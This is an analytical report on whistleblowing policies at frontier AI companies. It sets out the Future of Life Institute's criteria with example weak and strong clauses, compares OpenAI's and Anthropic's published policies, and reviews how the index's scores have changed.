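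Only the Future of Life Institute wrote its criteria for AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Three cover how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff can report safely in practice. The institute rates a policy's quality on the same 29 criteria it used in the November 2025 edition. It drew them from ISO 37002, the EU Directive and guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce, and added four on AI safety. AIWI supported this research and uses the index's data in its own assessments, so the two main public judges of these policies are not independent of each other.

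The institute rates each criterion from 0 to 10, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. If it finds no information, it gives a 0.

An evaluator can apply the criteria in roughly the order they affect a report, starting with who may send it. Invented examples of weak and strong policy clauses show what to look for under each criterion.

### 1. Who may report

An evaluator should check both who may use the channel and whom the company promises to protect, since the two groups don't always match. Terracol's principles open the channel to anyone who learns of wrongdoing through work, including contractors' staff, job applicants and former employees. The principles also protect colleagues, relatives, people who helped the reporter, and anyone a manager wrongly suspects of being the reporter. A policy that covers only employees would leave out the contractors and outside evaluators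 who test models.

- Weak: "Employees may raise concerns under this policy."
- Strong: "Anyone who learns of a concern through work with us, including contractors, evaluators and former staff, may report it. We protect them and anyone who helps them."

The policy should also protect people who make honest mistakes. Under Terracol's principles, a belief is reasonable if a peer with similar knowledge could share it, and the reporter's motive is irrelevant. A threat to discipline "malicious or unfounded reports" conflicts with these principles because it lets the company examine motives and punish people whose concerns it could not confirm. A strong clause limits discipline to cases where the company can show that the reporter knew the information was false.

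### 2. What they may report

A policy that covers only breaches of law and company rules excludes the hardest AI cases. Terracol defines wrongdoing as any act or omission that is "unlawful, abusive or can cause harm", which includes lawful but dangerous conduct. The institute's AI criteria add breaching the frontier safety framework, deceiving evaluators or regulators, suppressing test results, and applying pressure to release a model despite worrying levels of risk.

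- Weak: "Report any suspected violation of law or company policy."
- Strong: "Report anything we do, or are about to do, that could cause serious harm, even if it breaks no rule. This includes breaches of our safety framework and misleading statements about test results."

The weak clause does not help an engineer who thinks the company has followed its safety framework but the framework is inadequate. The words "about to do" also matter, because a warning about a model is most useful before release.

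A policy that keeps trade secrets out of reports would bar much of the evidence about a model, and such exclusions are against Terracol's principles. Staff also need to know where the policy's limits are. AIWI criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for not making clear what would trigger an independent investigation. Complaints about a worker's own contract usually go through a separate process. If a complaint combines a contract issue with a wider concern, the company should let the reporter choose the channel and should not transfer the complaint to another department without the reporter's consent.

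### 3. Channels and anonymity

A good policy offers several channels, written and spoken, and lets staff report to their managers. At least one channel should be anonymous, so that the company doesn't know who sent a report. This is different from a confidential channel, where the company knows the name but keeps it secret. A web form that requires a company login is therefore not anonymous, even if it doesn't ask for a name.

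- Weak: "You may leave your name off the form."
- Strong: "An outside provider runs the reporting site, which needs no login and stores no network addresses. You and the investigator can exchange messages and files through a case number."

If a reporting channel doesn't allow two-way messages, an investigator who needs more detail has to drop the case or try to work out who wrote the report. Transparency International's review of reporting software found that open-source tools tend to give reporters the best security, while commercial products focus more on ease of use.

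A company that doesn't accept anonymous reports may never hear from some employees: in a 2015 French survey, 20% said they would report only anonymously. Companies may worry that anonymity invites false reports. Terracol cites figures from Navex, a firm that supplies reporting systems, that show a modest gap, with investigators confirming 39% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. In a separate survey, 78% of European companies said abusive reports made up less than 2% of the total.

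No tool can hide a reporter whose message describes a test that only four people saw. An honest policy warns of this.

### 4. Who receives the report

The evaluator should find out who opens the report and whom that person answers to. AIWI objects to the legal team controlling the process, because company lawyers have a duty to the company, not to the reporter. The company might also claim legal privilege over its lawyers' discussions of the report, which could weaken the reporter's case in a retaliation lawsuit. Terracol's principles call for an impartial officer who reports directly to both the board and the head of the organisation, and for a separate procedure for complaints about that officer.

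- Weak: "The Legal team will review your concern and decide on next steps."
- Strong: "The head of integrity receives every report and answers to the board's audit committee. Nobody whom a report names may see or handle it."

Lawyers can still help, since they know how to preserve evidence and run fair interviews, but it becomes a problem when they decide what happens to the report. Moving that decision to a compliance team helps only if the team doesn't answer to the company's chief lawyer, so the evaluator may need the organisation chart as well as the policy.

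### 5. A route around senior executives

Ordinary channels can fail when a report concerns the chief executive or someone close to them. The institute's criteria include a separate route for such reports, for example to the board's audit committee. At an AI company, this route should cover executives' decisions as well as their misconduct. People who report safety concerns often question the judgement of those who approved a release but do not accuse them of wrongdoing.

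- Weak: "Please contact the General Counsel about concerns involving executives."
- Strong: "If your report concerns an executive, or a decision that an executive approved, it goes straight to the independent directors. Executives cannot see it."

Much depends on who sits on the receiving committee. A route to a board that the chief executive controls adds little.

### 6. Deadlines

Under Terracol's principles, a company should confirm receipt within a short, strict deadline and give feedback within three months, much as the EU Directive requires. It must then give further feedback at least every three months. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives companies a scale of answers. At the bottom, the company has no deadlines. At the top, it confirms receipt within seven days, gives an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, and reporters may go to the board or a regulator if it misses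 a deadline.

- Weak: "We aim to respond promptly."
- Strong: "We confirm receipt within two working days, update you every 30 days and decide within 90. If your concern is about a release, we decide before the release. If we miss a deadline, you may take the report to the board."

The company can never clearly break the weak promise. The sentence about releases matters because an answer within 90 days may still come too late to affect a release. Terracol suggests that organisations with many reports rank them by risk, but neither these principles nor the institute's criteria tie a deadline to a product release.

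### 7. Power to investigate, and AI expertise

Some reporting teams need management's approval to open a case. In the institute's survey, the best answer is that the team can investigate anyone, including senior management, and hire outside experts without needing approval.

- Weak: "Management will investigate where appropriate."
- Strong: "The integrity office may open an investigation, inspect training records and test results, and hire outside AI experts, all without management's approval."

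An investigator who handles expense fraud well may be unable to judge whether a team properly tested a model for dangerous abilities. The investigator can ask the company's own researchers, but because few people understand any given test, the expert consulted may have designed it, or may sit next to the reporter and recognise the complaint. A good policy therefore says how investigators will hide case details from internal experts and when they will consult outside experts instead.

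### 8. Appeal

Safety disputes often depend on judgement. Two competent researchers can read the same test results and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, so a reporter needs a way to ask for a second review. The institute's criteria call for a formal right of appeal to an independent body or a board committee. Terracol's principles let both the reporter and the accused appeal, and let the reporter comment on the findings before they become final.

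- Weak: "The company will inform you of its final decision."
- Strong: "Within 30 days of the decision, you may ask a board committee that took no part in the case to review it. The committee will give you its reasons in writing."

### 9. Confidentiality

Staff who report under their own names need to know exactly who will learn their identity. Under Terracol's principles, only the people handling the report may know the reporter's identity, or any detail that could reveal it, unless the reporter agrees. If the law forces the company to disclose the name, the company should normally warn the reporter first.

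- Weak: "We will keep your identity confidential as far as possible."
- Strong: "Only the case handlers will know who you are. We will share your name, or details that point to you, only with your written consent or under a legal duty, and we will tell you first unless the law forbids it."

A policy that promises confidentiality "as far as possible" lets the company decide afterwards what was possible. A strong policy punishes breaches of confidentiality and forbids attempts to identify a reporter, which Terracol counts as retaliation.

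### 10. Retaliation, and later checks for it

Most companies will promise not to retaliate, so how a policy defines retaliation matters more than the promise. Besides dismissal, Terracol's examples include poor reviews, withheld promotion, smaller budgets, bad references, lawsuits and attempts to discredit people by questioning their mental health. For an AI researcher, the equivalent of a smaller budget could be losing computing power or access to a model, which can end a project without any formal penalty.

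- Weak: "We do not tolerate retaliation."
- Strong: "Retaliation is any harm linked to a report, such as dismissal, a poor review, lost equity, exclusion from meetings or reduced access to computing power. We will check with you after three, six, 12 and 24 months. If you suffer harm, the person responsible must show that your report played no part."

The list of reportable harms should offer examples and leave room for others. Checks for retaliation after a case closes matter because a manager can wait until then to write a poor review. The institute asks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and no company earned any points for this in the institute's November 2025 or July 2026 edition.

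A policy that promises no retaliation should also state how the company punishes people who retaliate and how it makes up for the harm to the whistleblower, for instance by giving back a job, a project or lost pay.

### 11. The right to report outside

The institute's criteria ask companies to tell staff about outside channels and about their right to use them independently of the internal process.

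- Weak: "Nothing in this policy limits disclosures that the law protects."
- Strong: "You may contact any regulator, law enforcement agency or government AI safety institute at any time. You need not report to us first, and you need not tell us before or afterwards."

A weak clause may be legally sound, but it helps only readers who already know which disclosures the law protects. A clause that tells staff to "exhaust internal channels first" is worse, because it gives the company advance notice and may deter people from using a legal right.

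Few workers have legal protection when they approach a private third party, so a company that wants to permit this must do so explicitly. The institute gives companies credit for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when internal and regulatory channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

### 12. Legal force

These promises may offer little protection if the company can dismiss a reporter at will and the worker cannot enforce the policy. One criterion in Terracol's framework is whether the organisation has made its policy legally binding, especially where it promises more than national law requires. Another is whether the organisation explains which protections are legal rights and which are voluntary.

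- Weak: "This policy is not a contract and does not alter at-will employment."
- Strong: "This policy is part of your employment contract. We may not dismiss or penalise you because of a report, and you may enforce this promise in court. If another agreement conflicts with this policy, the policy prevails."

A weak clause may be in the employment contract or staff handbook, so reading the policy alone isn't enough. A strong clause forbids dismissal only *because of* a report, so an employer with earlier records of poor performance could still dismiss someone who had filed one. This partly answers the objection employers can raise that a binding promise would let poor performers protect their jobs by filing a report, though employers would still face more lawsuits. Whether a particular clause binds the company depends on local law, so a lawyer would need to assess it.

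### 13. Published outcomes

*Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025) identifies fear of futility, the belief that reporting will change nothing, as the main reason people stay silent. Published results can counter that fear and show outsiders whether anyone uses the system.

- Weak: "We regularly review the effectiveness of this policy."
- Strong: "Each year we publish the number of reports, the share we upheld, how long we took, and the number and outcome of retaliation complaints."

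The number of reports is hard to interpret without the other figures. A low number could mean that the company has few problems, or that staff don't know about the channel or don't trust it. Small companies may worry that exact figures would expose a reporter. Nowers and Terracol suggest publishing ranges instead, such as "1–3".

### Where the standards differ

All three standards call for a wide range of protected people, several channels, an impartial recipient, quick confirmation of receipt and protection for honest mistakes. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute rated ISO 37002 against the institute's own criteria and gave it 8.35 out of 10. The institute had drawn on ISO 37002 to write those criteria, so a high score was likely, and the low marks on individual criteria are more informative.

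| Topic | ISO 37002 (institute's rating out of 10) | Transparency International | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the media or the public | 3 | Protects it without listing conditions | Protects it if other channels fail or the danger is imminent |
| Appeal | 4 | For the reporter and the accused | To an independent body or board committee |
| Feedback to the reporter | 6 | Within three months, then at least every three months | Within three months |
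| Outside checks on the system | 3 | Regular independent reviews | Third-party audit and certification |
| Legal force of the policy | No rating | Asks whether the policy is binding | No criterion |
| AI safety | No rating | No specific rules, but covers any conduct that can cause harm | Four criteria |

The most serious gap is that the institute's index has no criterion for legal force, so a company could score 10 on all 29 criteria with a policy that no worker could enforce. Transparency International's standards cover legal force, but they were not written for AI and contain nothing on safety frameworks or misled evaluators. Anyone judging an AI company's policy therefore needs both the index and the standards.

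### Which criteria are essential

A criterion is essential if failing it would make the channel useless or dangerous to a well-informed worker, whatever else the policy contains. By that test, the policy must cover both the person reporting and the concern they raise, and it must let them exchange messages with the recipient anonymously. The recipient must be independent of the accused, and there must be a way to report that bypasses senior executives. The company must also keep names confidential, ban retaliation in broad terms and leave staff free to go to a regulator without telling the company first.

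Anyone who intends to rely on the company's promises needs a legally binding policy, though a non-binding one can still describe a useful procedure. Deadlines are desirable in most industries and essential when a release is close.

Appeals, later checks, staff training, outside certification and rules on keeping records are desirable because they improve a system that already works. A worker who can go to a regulator, for example, can manage without an internal appeal. Outcome data is harder to classify because reporters can manage without it, but outsiders need it to judge whether the system works. Terracol's principles require organisations to report publicly every year.

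A strong clause can partly make up for a weak one, so before failing a policy on one criterion, the evaluator should check whether another clause compensates. For example, loose confidentiality rules do less harm if the reporting site really hides the names of the people who use it.

### What an average hides

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 sheet has 29 criteria in five groups: eight on channels and coverage, seven on protection, five on investigations, five on governance of the system and four on AI safety. The institute averages the ratings within each group and then averages the groups, so each group supplies a fifth of the total, however many criteria it contains. An anonymous two-way channel, one of eight criteria in its group, counts for 2.5% of the total (1/5 × 1/8), while a rule on how long to keep records, one of five, counts for 4%.

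Suppose Company A scores 10 on every criterion except four, where it scores 0: anonymous reporting, confidentiality, an impartial recipient and information about outside channels. Its group averages are 7.5, 8.6, 8, 10 and 10, for a total of 8.8. Company B scores 10 on everything except the governance group, where it scores 0 because it has no training, certification, performance figures or rules on records. Its total is 8.0. Company A ranks higher, but Company B's staff could report far more safely, because Company A's staff have to give their names to someone who may answer to the person they accuse.

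The final grades soften this effect because a panel of outside experts sees the individual ratings and chooses its own weights when it grades each company's governance. The average does not reflect the panel's judgement.

A score of 0 can also mean either that the company lacks a safeguard or that it has disclosed nothing about it. Scoring nondisclosure as 0 gives companies a reason to disclose, but it makes the total a poor estimate of a policy's quality. Meta's total rose from 2.2 in November 2025 to 4.7 in July 2026. Fortune reported in December 2025 that Meta was the only one of five American companies that had not answered the survey. Meta did answer for the later edition, so some of the rise may reflect new answers rather than a better policy. The institute also cannot verify what companies tell it.

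Ratings can also change sharply. The institute gave OpenAI a score of 10 for anonymous two-way reporting in November 2025 and 0 in July 2026, although AIWI had judged that OpenAI's January 2026 policy met California's core requirement for an anonymous channel. The drop changed OpenAI's total by only a quarter of a point.

A better method is to mark each essential criterion as pass, fail or unknown, cite the clause that justifies each mark, and list the desirable criteria separately. This shows a worker which safeguard is missing, though it doesn't produce a neat ranking.

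### Long and short policies

A longer policy is not necessarily better. When OpenAI expanded its policy from three pages to 13, AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The additions included deadlines and a separate category for AI safety concerns. But AIWI found no binding language on retaliation beyond what the law requires, no appeal process and nothing about how the company monitors the reporting system.

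An invented policy of about 70 words could pass most of the essential tests:

"Anyone who works with us may report a danger, whether or not it breaks the law. An outside provider takes anonymous reports, relays questions and replies, and passes everything to the independent directors, who answer within 14 days. Only they will know any name you give. You may go to any regulator first, without telling us. We will not punish you in any way for reporting, and you can sue us if we do."

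Staff would still need details such as contact addresses, the steps of an investigation and the rules in each country, but extra pages can add exceptions. A useful measure of a policy is the number of sentences that commit a named person to a specific action, preferably with a deadline.

Detail can even narrow a policy's protection, because a company can argue that anything missing from a closed list of retaliatory acts is allowed. OpenAI made a related point in its survey answers, saying that its policy forbids retaliation and the law already establishes that this can include dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. That answer is fair for those acts but less reassuring about exclusion from meetings or lost access to a model, where a worker may have to argue that retaliation took place at all.

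### Is the text worth scoring?

A company could quickly write all 13 strong clauses and then ignore them. In its own index, the institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Transparency International's *A framework for optimal whistleblower protection* warns that some organisations treat reporting systems as a box-ticking exercise. Terracol's framework asks organisations whose systems have run for some time to base their answers on actual results where they can. Scoring may make matters worse if companies add clauses that earn points and change nothing else.

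This objection is right about good scores, but a bad text is still evidence of a weak system. If a company has no anonymous channel, a friendly culture cannot supply one. If the policy sends complaints about the chief executive to the chief executive's deputy, a worker has to rely on the deputy being willing to challenge their boss. Informal goodwill can help, but it may disappear when a manager leaves. Text scores are therefore better for ruling out weak systems than for ranking strong ones.

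Specific wording also makes a company's practice easier to judge. If a company promises an answer within 30 days and sends none, the whistleblower can prove the failure to a board, a journalist or a court. This is much harder if the company promised only to respond "promptly". An evaluator who doesn't read the policy's text has no agreed standard for judging what the company does.

It is less clear that scoring leads companies to improve. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when AIWI's assessment arrived, and SB 53 may have prompted some of the changes. Cooperation with the institute's survey has not grown steadily either. Five of the nine companies answered for the July 2026 edition, and xAI, which had answered before, did not.

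## The criteria applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only large AI developers whose whistleblowing policies an evaluator can check clause by clause. For the others, an evaluator has to rely on codes of conduct, survey answers and a few public statements, which support weaker conclusions.

### Which version to read

OpenAI's current policy is dated 12 January 2026 at the foot of each page. Copies of the 2024 version still circulate, and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grading sheet links to both, so the footer is worth checking. Anthropic's February 2026 revision replaced the December 2025 version that AIWI reviewed, so some commentary on Anthropic describes a policy no longer in force. Neither company appears to have published a newer version.

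### OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sorts reports into two categories. Misconduct is conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or a company policy, or that creates a health or safety risk in the workplace. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include insufficient safeguards against known misuse, gaps in testing before a launch, and risks from a model's new abilities. The policy meets the criterion for material scope because this second category is broad and doesn't require a broken rule.

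OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and works out whether someone broke a law or policy. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The reporter gets an update within 30 days of the report, "absent extenuating circumstances". In some cases, such as those about harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

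The procedure for safety concerns has none of these deadlines. The compliance team discusses the concern with experts and may pass it to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on severe risks) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that involves the right people. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". On timing, it promises only that Compliance will tell the reporter when the review is over. The reviewers check whether the right decision makers had enough information, not whether their decision was safe.

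OpenAI's reason for the lighter procedure is that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context, and people can disagree about one in good faith. An investigator who is good at establishing who broke a rule may be no help in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. That justifies a different kind of review, but not the lack of a deadline.

Some reports fit both categories. OpenAI lists a breach of its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework, as a safety concern, but it lists illegal acts and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A report that a team forgot a required test would probably get the review, but a report that the team skipped it on purpose could get the investigation. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, a reporter could argue that any breach of the framework breaks the law and is therefore misconduct.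 If the facts support that argument, it makes sense to include it in the report and ask for the misconduct procedure.

### Who handles a report at OpenAI

OpenAI staff can take a misconduct concern to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous spoken or written reports. OpenAI prefers safety concerns to start in ordinary discussion, but staff can take them to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify the reporter, and that it sends its questions through the line so the reporter can answer anonymously.

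Compliance runs the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and coordinates with the experts who help to assess it. The Legal team had much more control under the 2024 policy, and AIWI counts the change as a partial fix. But the current text does not state whom Compliance answers to, and neither does the EU appendix, which calls Compliance "the impartial function". In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that its whistleblowing team can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without management's approval, but neither promise is in the policy.

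OpenAI's policy has no separate route for a report about the chief executive. OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct allegations, and Compliance may send a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but in both cases company staff decide whether to tell the directors. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy's list of contacts includes neither.

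Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI can use the policy. The policy mentions former employees only in its EU appendix. In a footnote to the section on misconduct, OpenAI asks contract workers to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation is one of the better clauses in its policy. It includes attempted dismissal, demotion and reduced responsibilities, as well as subtler patterns such as deliberately isolating someone. But OpenAI exempts "honest feedback or performance management", which is how a manager would describe a poor review written after an employee reports a concern. The policy does not specify who must prove the motive.

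### Reporting outside OpenAI

Staff may report to an outside authority at any time without notifying OpenAI first. OpenAI lists the SEC, federal labour agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. It recommends the hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues" as well as for breaches of SB 53. Including Congress goes further than SB 53, whose wording may not cover members of Congress.

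This freedom covers only public authorities. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", and it expects staff to report colleagues who do this. The examples also include using unapproved communication channels and taking documents out of the company's systems "unless protected by law". OpenAI attaches that exception to the rule on documents but not to the rule on disclosure, although it states elsewhere that protected disclosures override its confidentiality agreements.

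A researcher who sends a worrying test result to an outside evaluator without permission may therefore be both raising a safety concern and committing misconduct. According to Common Dreams, an OpenAI spokesperson described the dismissals of October 2026 in similar terms, referring to conduct "outside established company procedures".

OpenAI's survey answers describe broader protection than its policy provides. One question was whether the policy explicitly protects people who go to outside parties, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest option, and added a note that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. The policy does protect those disclosures, but its protection is too narrow to justify "Full".

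The EU appendix gives European staff more protection and covers everyone the Whistleblower Directive protects. People who report concerns can ask for a meeting, and OpenAI needs their consent to share their identity beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires it. The appendix also explains when the law protects disclosure to the media or civil-society organisations. Most of this restates the Directive, but no law prevents OpenAI from extending the consent rule to staff in San Francisco, who have only a promise that names will be shared on a "strict need-to-know basis".

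### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI

AIWI found that the policy at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations and called it the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. It counted the new deadlines among the critical improvements, but they deserve less credit than AIWI gave them because they apply only to misconduct. Someone who reports a safety concern could still be met with the silence that AIWI criticised in the old policy.

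AIWI also compared the text with SB 53 and found four commitments missing:

- monthly updates to the reporter during an investigation;
- quarterly reports to officers and directors;
- an annual notice to staff of their rights;
- a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders.

OpenAI may do these things without having written them into the policy. It may go beyond the law on one point, since it does not restrict the anonymous channel to the "covered employees" of SB 53.

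OpenAI also gives no assurance that it won't claim legal privilege over discussions of a report. AIWI warns that well-informed insiders may avoid the channel unless OpenAI settles doubts about its independence, legal force and accountability, especially for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and promised a fuller one.

### Anthropic's public policy covers only its RSP

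Misconduct that does not breach the RSP falls under a broader Safety and Compliance Reporting policy, which Anthropic has not published. In its July 2026 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic described an "internal whistleblowing policy" that covers violations of law, company policies and its own standards. Outsiders can't check who receives those reports or how the people who make them are protected.

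Even some safety concerns may fall outside the public policy. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on its commitments, describes two safety frameworks. The RSP is voluntary, and its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic uses the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53. That framework also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An employee who thinks the company has mishandled a cyberattack risk may be reporting a breach of the Frontier Compliance Framework, but the public reporting policy refers to the RSP.

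An engineer who believes a release is dangerous even though it complies with the RSP also has nothing to report under this policy. The hub lists two other channels she could use: a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of Anthropic's services. The hub describes only the channel for RSP violations as anonymous.

That channel runs on software from Navex, an outside provider. Someone making a report can use a personal device and receives a password for logging back in to exchange messages.

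By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP. When AIWI reviewed the December version, Jared Kaplan held that role, and reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. Under the current version, the reporter can choose among senior recipients, which helps if the concern is about one of them, but helps less if it is about a decision the leadership made together. The board receives quarterly updates on reports, a commitment missing from OpenAI's policy, but an update could easily arrive after the release that a report is about.

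Staff can also discuss a possible breach informally, without triggering an investigation, which helps if they are unsure whether the RSP covers what they saw. But an employee may then believe they have reported a problem when the company has no duty to act on it. Anyone who wants an answer on the record should file a formal report after the conversation.

Anthropic tells whistleblowers to leave sensitive technical details out of their reports. This makes sense for security, because the reports pass through an outside company's software, but the details are often the evidence. For example, it is hard to assess a claim that a test understated a model's ability to help with weapons without seeing the test. The investigator has to obtain it separately, and asking for it may reveal who complained. A whistleblower can reduce this problem by naming the document and where it is stored, without copying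 its contents.

Anthropic's policy protects outside reports only if they concern violations of law. OpenAI's policy is broader, since it invites reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues to the attorney general whether or not OpenAI has broken a law. An Anthropic employee who wants to warn a regulator about a danger that breaks no law has to rely on statutes for protection.

AIWI praised Anthropic's commitment, in the December version, to check compliance with the policy through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews", a feature OpenAI lacks. AIWI had no details of what Anthropic measures. It also could not identify the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects staff who raise RSP concerns internally.

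### The essential criteria, marked

The table marks both public policies against the essential criteria, along with deadlines and legal force.

| Criterion | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the person | Pass for staff and contractors; former staff only in the EU | Pass for employees; research partners appear to be included |
| Covers the concern | Pass, including lawful dangers | Pass for breaches of the RSP; fail for anything else |
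| Anonymous two-way channel | Pass | Pass |
| Independent recipient | Unknown: no reporting line given for Compliance | Fail by default: the executive in charge of the RSP |
| Route around senior executives | Fail | Pass for a report about one executive; unknown for the whole leadership |
| Confidential names | Pass, with a consent rule only in the EU | Pass |
| Broad ban on retaliation | Pass, with an exemption for performance management | Pass |
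| Free to go to a regulator | Pass | Pass for violations of law only |
| Deadlines | Pass for misconduct; fail for safety concerns | Fail |
| Legal force | Fail: no binding language | Unknown |

Which policy is better depends on the worker's concern. OpenAI's is more useful to someone who fears a danger that breaks no rule, though they may wait indefinitely for an answer. Someone who thinks the company has broken its own safety framework has a clearer route at Anthropic, because its policy exists for that purpose and the report goes to a named officer.

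### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and it applies to contract workers as well as employees. In its answers to the November 2025 survey, Google told the Future of Life Institute that it also has "several internal policies that cover whistleblowing". It said these cover breaches of its safety framework, lawful safety concerns, pressure to lower safety standards, and misleading statements about AI to outsiders. Google also claimed to fully protect staff who turn to outside parties when internal channels fail, but confirmed that it uses clauses that limit public disclosure. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell how those clauses affect that protection.

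Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that its staff can read, but the public can see only a summary in its code of conduct and a separate harassment policy. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. Staff could report anonymously, and all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. That design would fail the test of whether staff can bypass senior executives, because a report about a release could go to the executive responsible for it.

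xAI's answers, also from November 2025, describe the narrowest policy of the five. The only concerns it explicitly covers are violations of laws and regulations. Staff can report to a manager, the legal department, HR or a public authority. xAI allows anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it has no deadlines. In an earlier survey answer it had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the policy applied only to xAI employees. A tester on contract, or a researcher worried about a lawful release, would have no clear place in it.

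The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics, though it does not rate Microsoft. None of the frontier developers rated in the index publishes such statistics. These figures show that people use a system, but not whether it can handle a complaint about an AI model.

Among the smaller developers in the index, Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel that lets "users" report issues or suspected fraud. Alibaba's code of ethics sends reports to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

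### How the scores changed

The table shows the Future of Life Institute's total scores for policy quality, out of 10. The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), the second from its November 2025 sheet and the third from its July 2026 index.

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
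| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google's score more than tripled in four months, although Google had not published a policy. Anthropic's nearly doubled a month before it published one. The main change was that both companies had answered the survey, which only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had done in July 2025.

The survey probably does not explain the whole change. OpenAI answered both times and kept the same three-page policy, yet its score rose by 1.24 points, from 3.56 to 4.8. That rise must come from fuller answers or from raters who judged the same text differently. If Google's score would have risen by the same amount without the survey answers, 2.12 points of its 3.36-point rise remain, or 63%. For Anthropic, the same calculation leaves 1.02 of 2.26 points, or 45%. Meta answered neither survey and its score fell slightly,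 so using Meta as the baseline would attribute the entire rise at both companies to the survey. Survey answers therefore account for between about half of the change and all of it.

The individual ratings show the same pattern. Google's ratings for protecting reports about its safety framework and reports to AI safety bodies both rose from 0 to 10. The four AI safety criteria accounted for 1.7 points of the rise in its overall score, about half. Much of the improvement comes from companies' own descriptions of documents that nobody outside the companies has read.

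The July 2026 edition is the first to rate the current texts from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the ratings are unsteady. Google told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year and skipped the whistleblowing questions. The raters still changed 11 of its 29 ratings, and its total rose by 0.7. Google's total may also be wrong, because its four AI safety ratings are all 10 but the sheet gives their average as 9. With an average of 10, Google would score about 5.8 and rank first despite having no public policy. The gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 between the top three are too small to support a ranking.

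### Rescoring the current policies

An evaluator can rescore a few criteria against the published texts and see how much the total changes. A change in one rating changes the total by that amount divided by the number of criteria in its group and then by five, since the five groups count equally. The unrounded totals are 5.38 for OpenAI and 5.65 for Anthropic.

The first four rows show ratings of OpenAI's policy for an AI safety concern, and the last two show ratings of Anthropic's policy for a breach of the RSP.

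| Company and criterion | Institute | Rescored | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: anonymous two-way reporting | 0 | 10 | +10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = +0.25 |
| OpenAI: separate channel for reports on executives | 10 | 0 | −10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = −0.25 |
| OpenAI: acknowledgement within seven days | 10 | 0 | −10 ÷ 5 ÷ 5 = −0.40 |
| OpenAI: feedback within three months | 10 | 0 | −10 ÷ 5 ÷ 5 = −0.40 |
| Anthropic: separate channel for reports on executives | 0 | 5 | +5 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = +0.125 |
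| Anthropic: protection for reports to AI safety bodies | 10 | 5 | −5 ÷ 4 ÷ 5 = −0.25 |

OpenAI's total falls to 4.58 and Anthropic's to about 5.5. The first two changes to OpenAI's score cancel out, but both reflect large disagreements with the institute about essential criteria. The Integrity Line clearly offers two-way anonymous contact, and the policy clearly lacks a direct line to the board. The 5s for Anthropic are judgement calls. A choice of senior recipients deserves some credit but is not an independent channel, and protection for reports of lawbreaking covers only some of the concerns an AI safety body would want to hear.

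The deadlines matter most. They added 0.8 points to OpenAI's score between November 2025 and July 2026, more than its net gain of 0.6. OpenAI's new policy earns those points for misconduct reports, so its total there stays at 5.4. For safety concerns, which the index is meant to encourage people to report, it doesn't earn them and scores slightly below the 4.8 that the institute gave the old policy.

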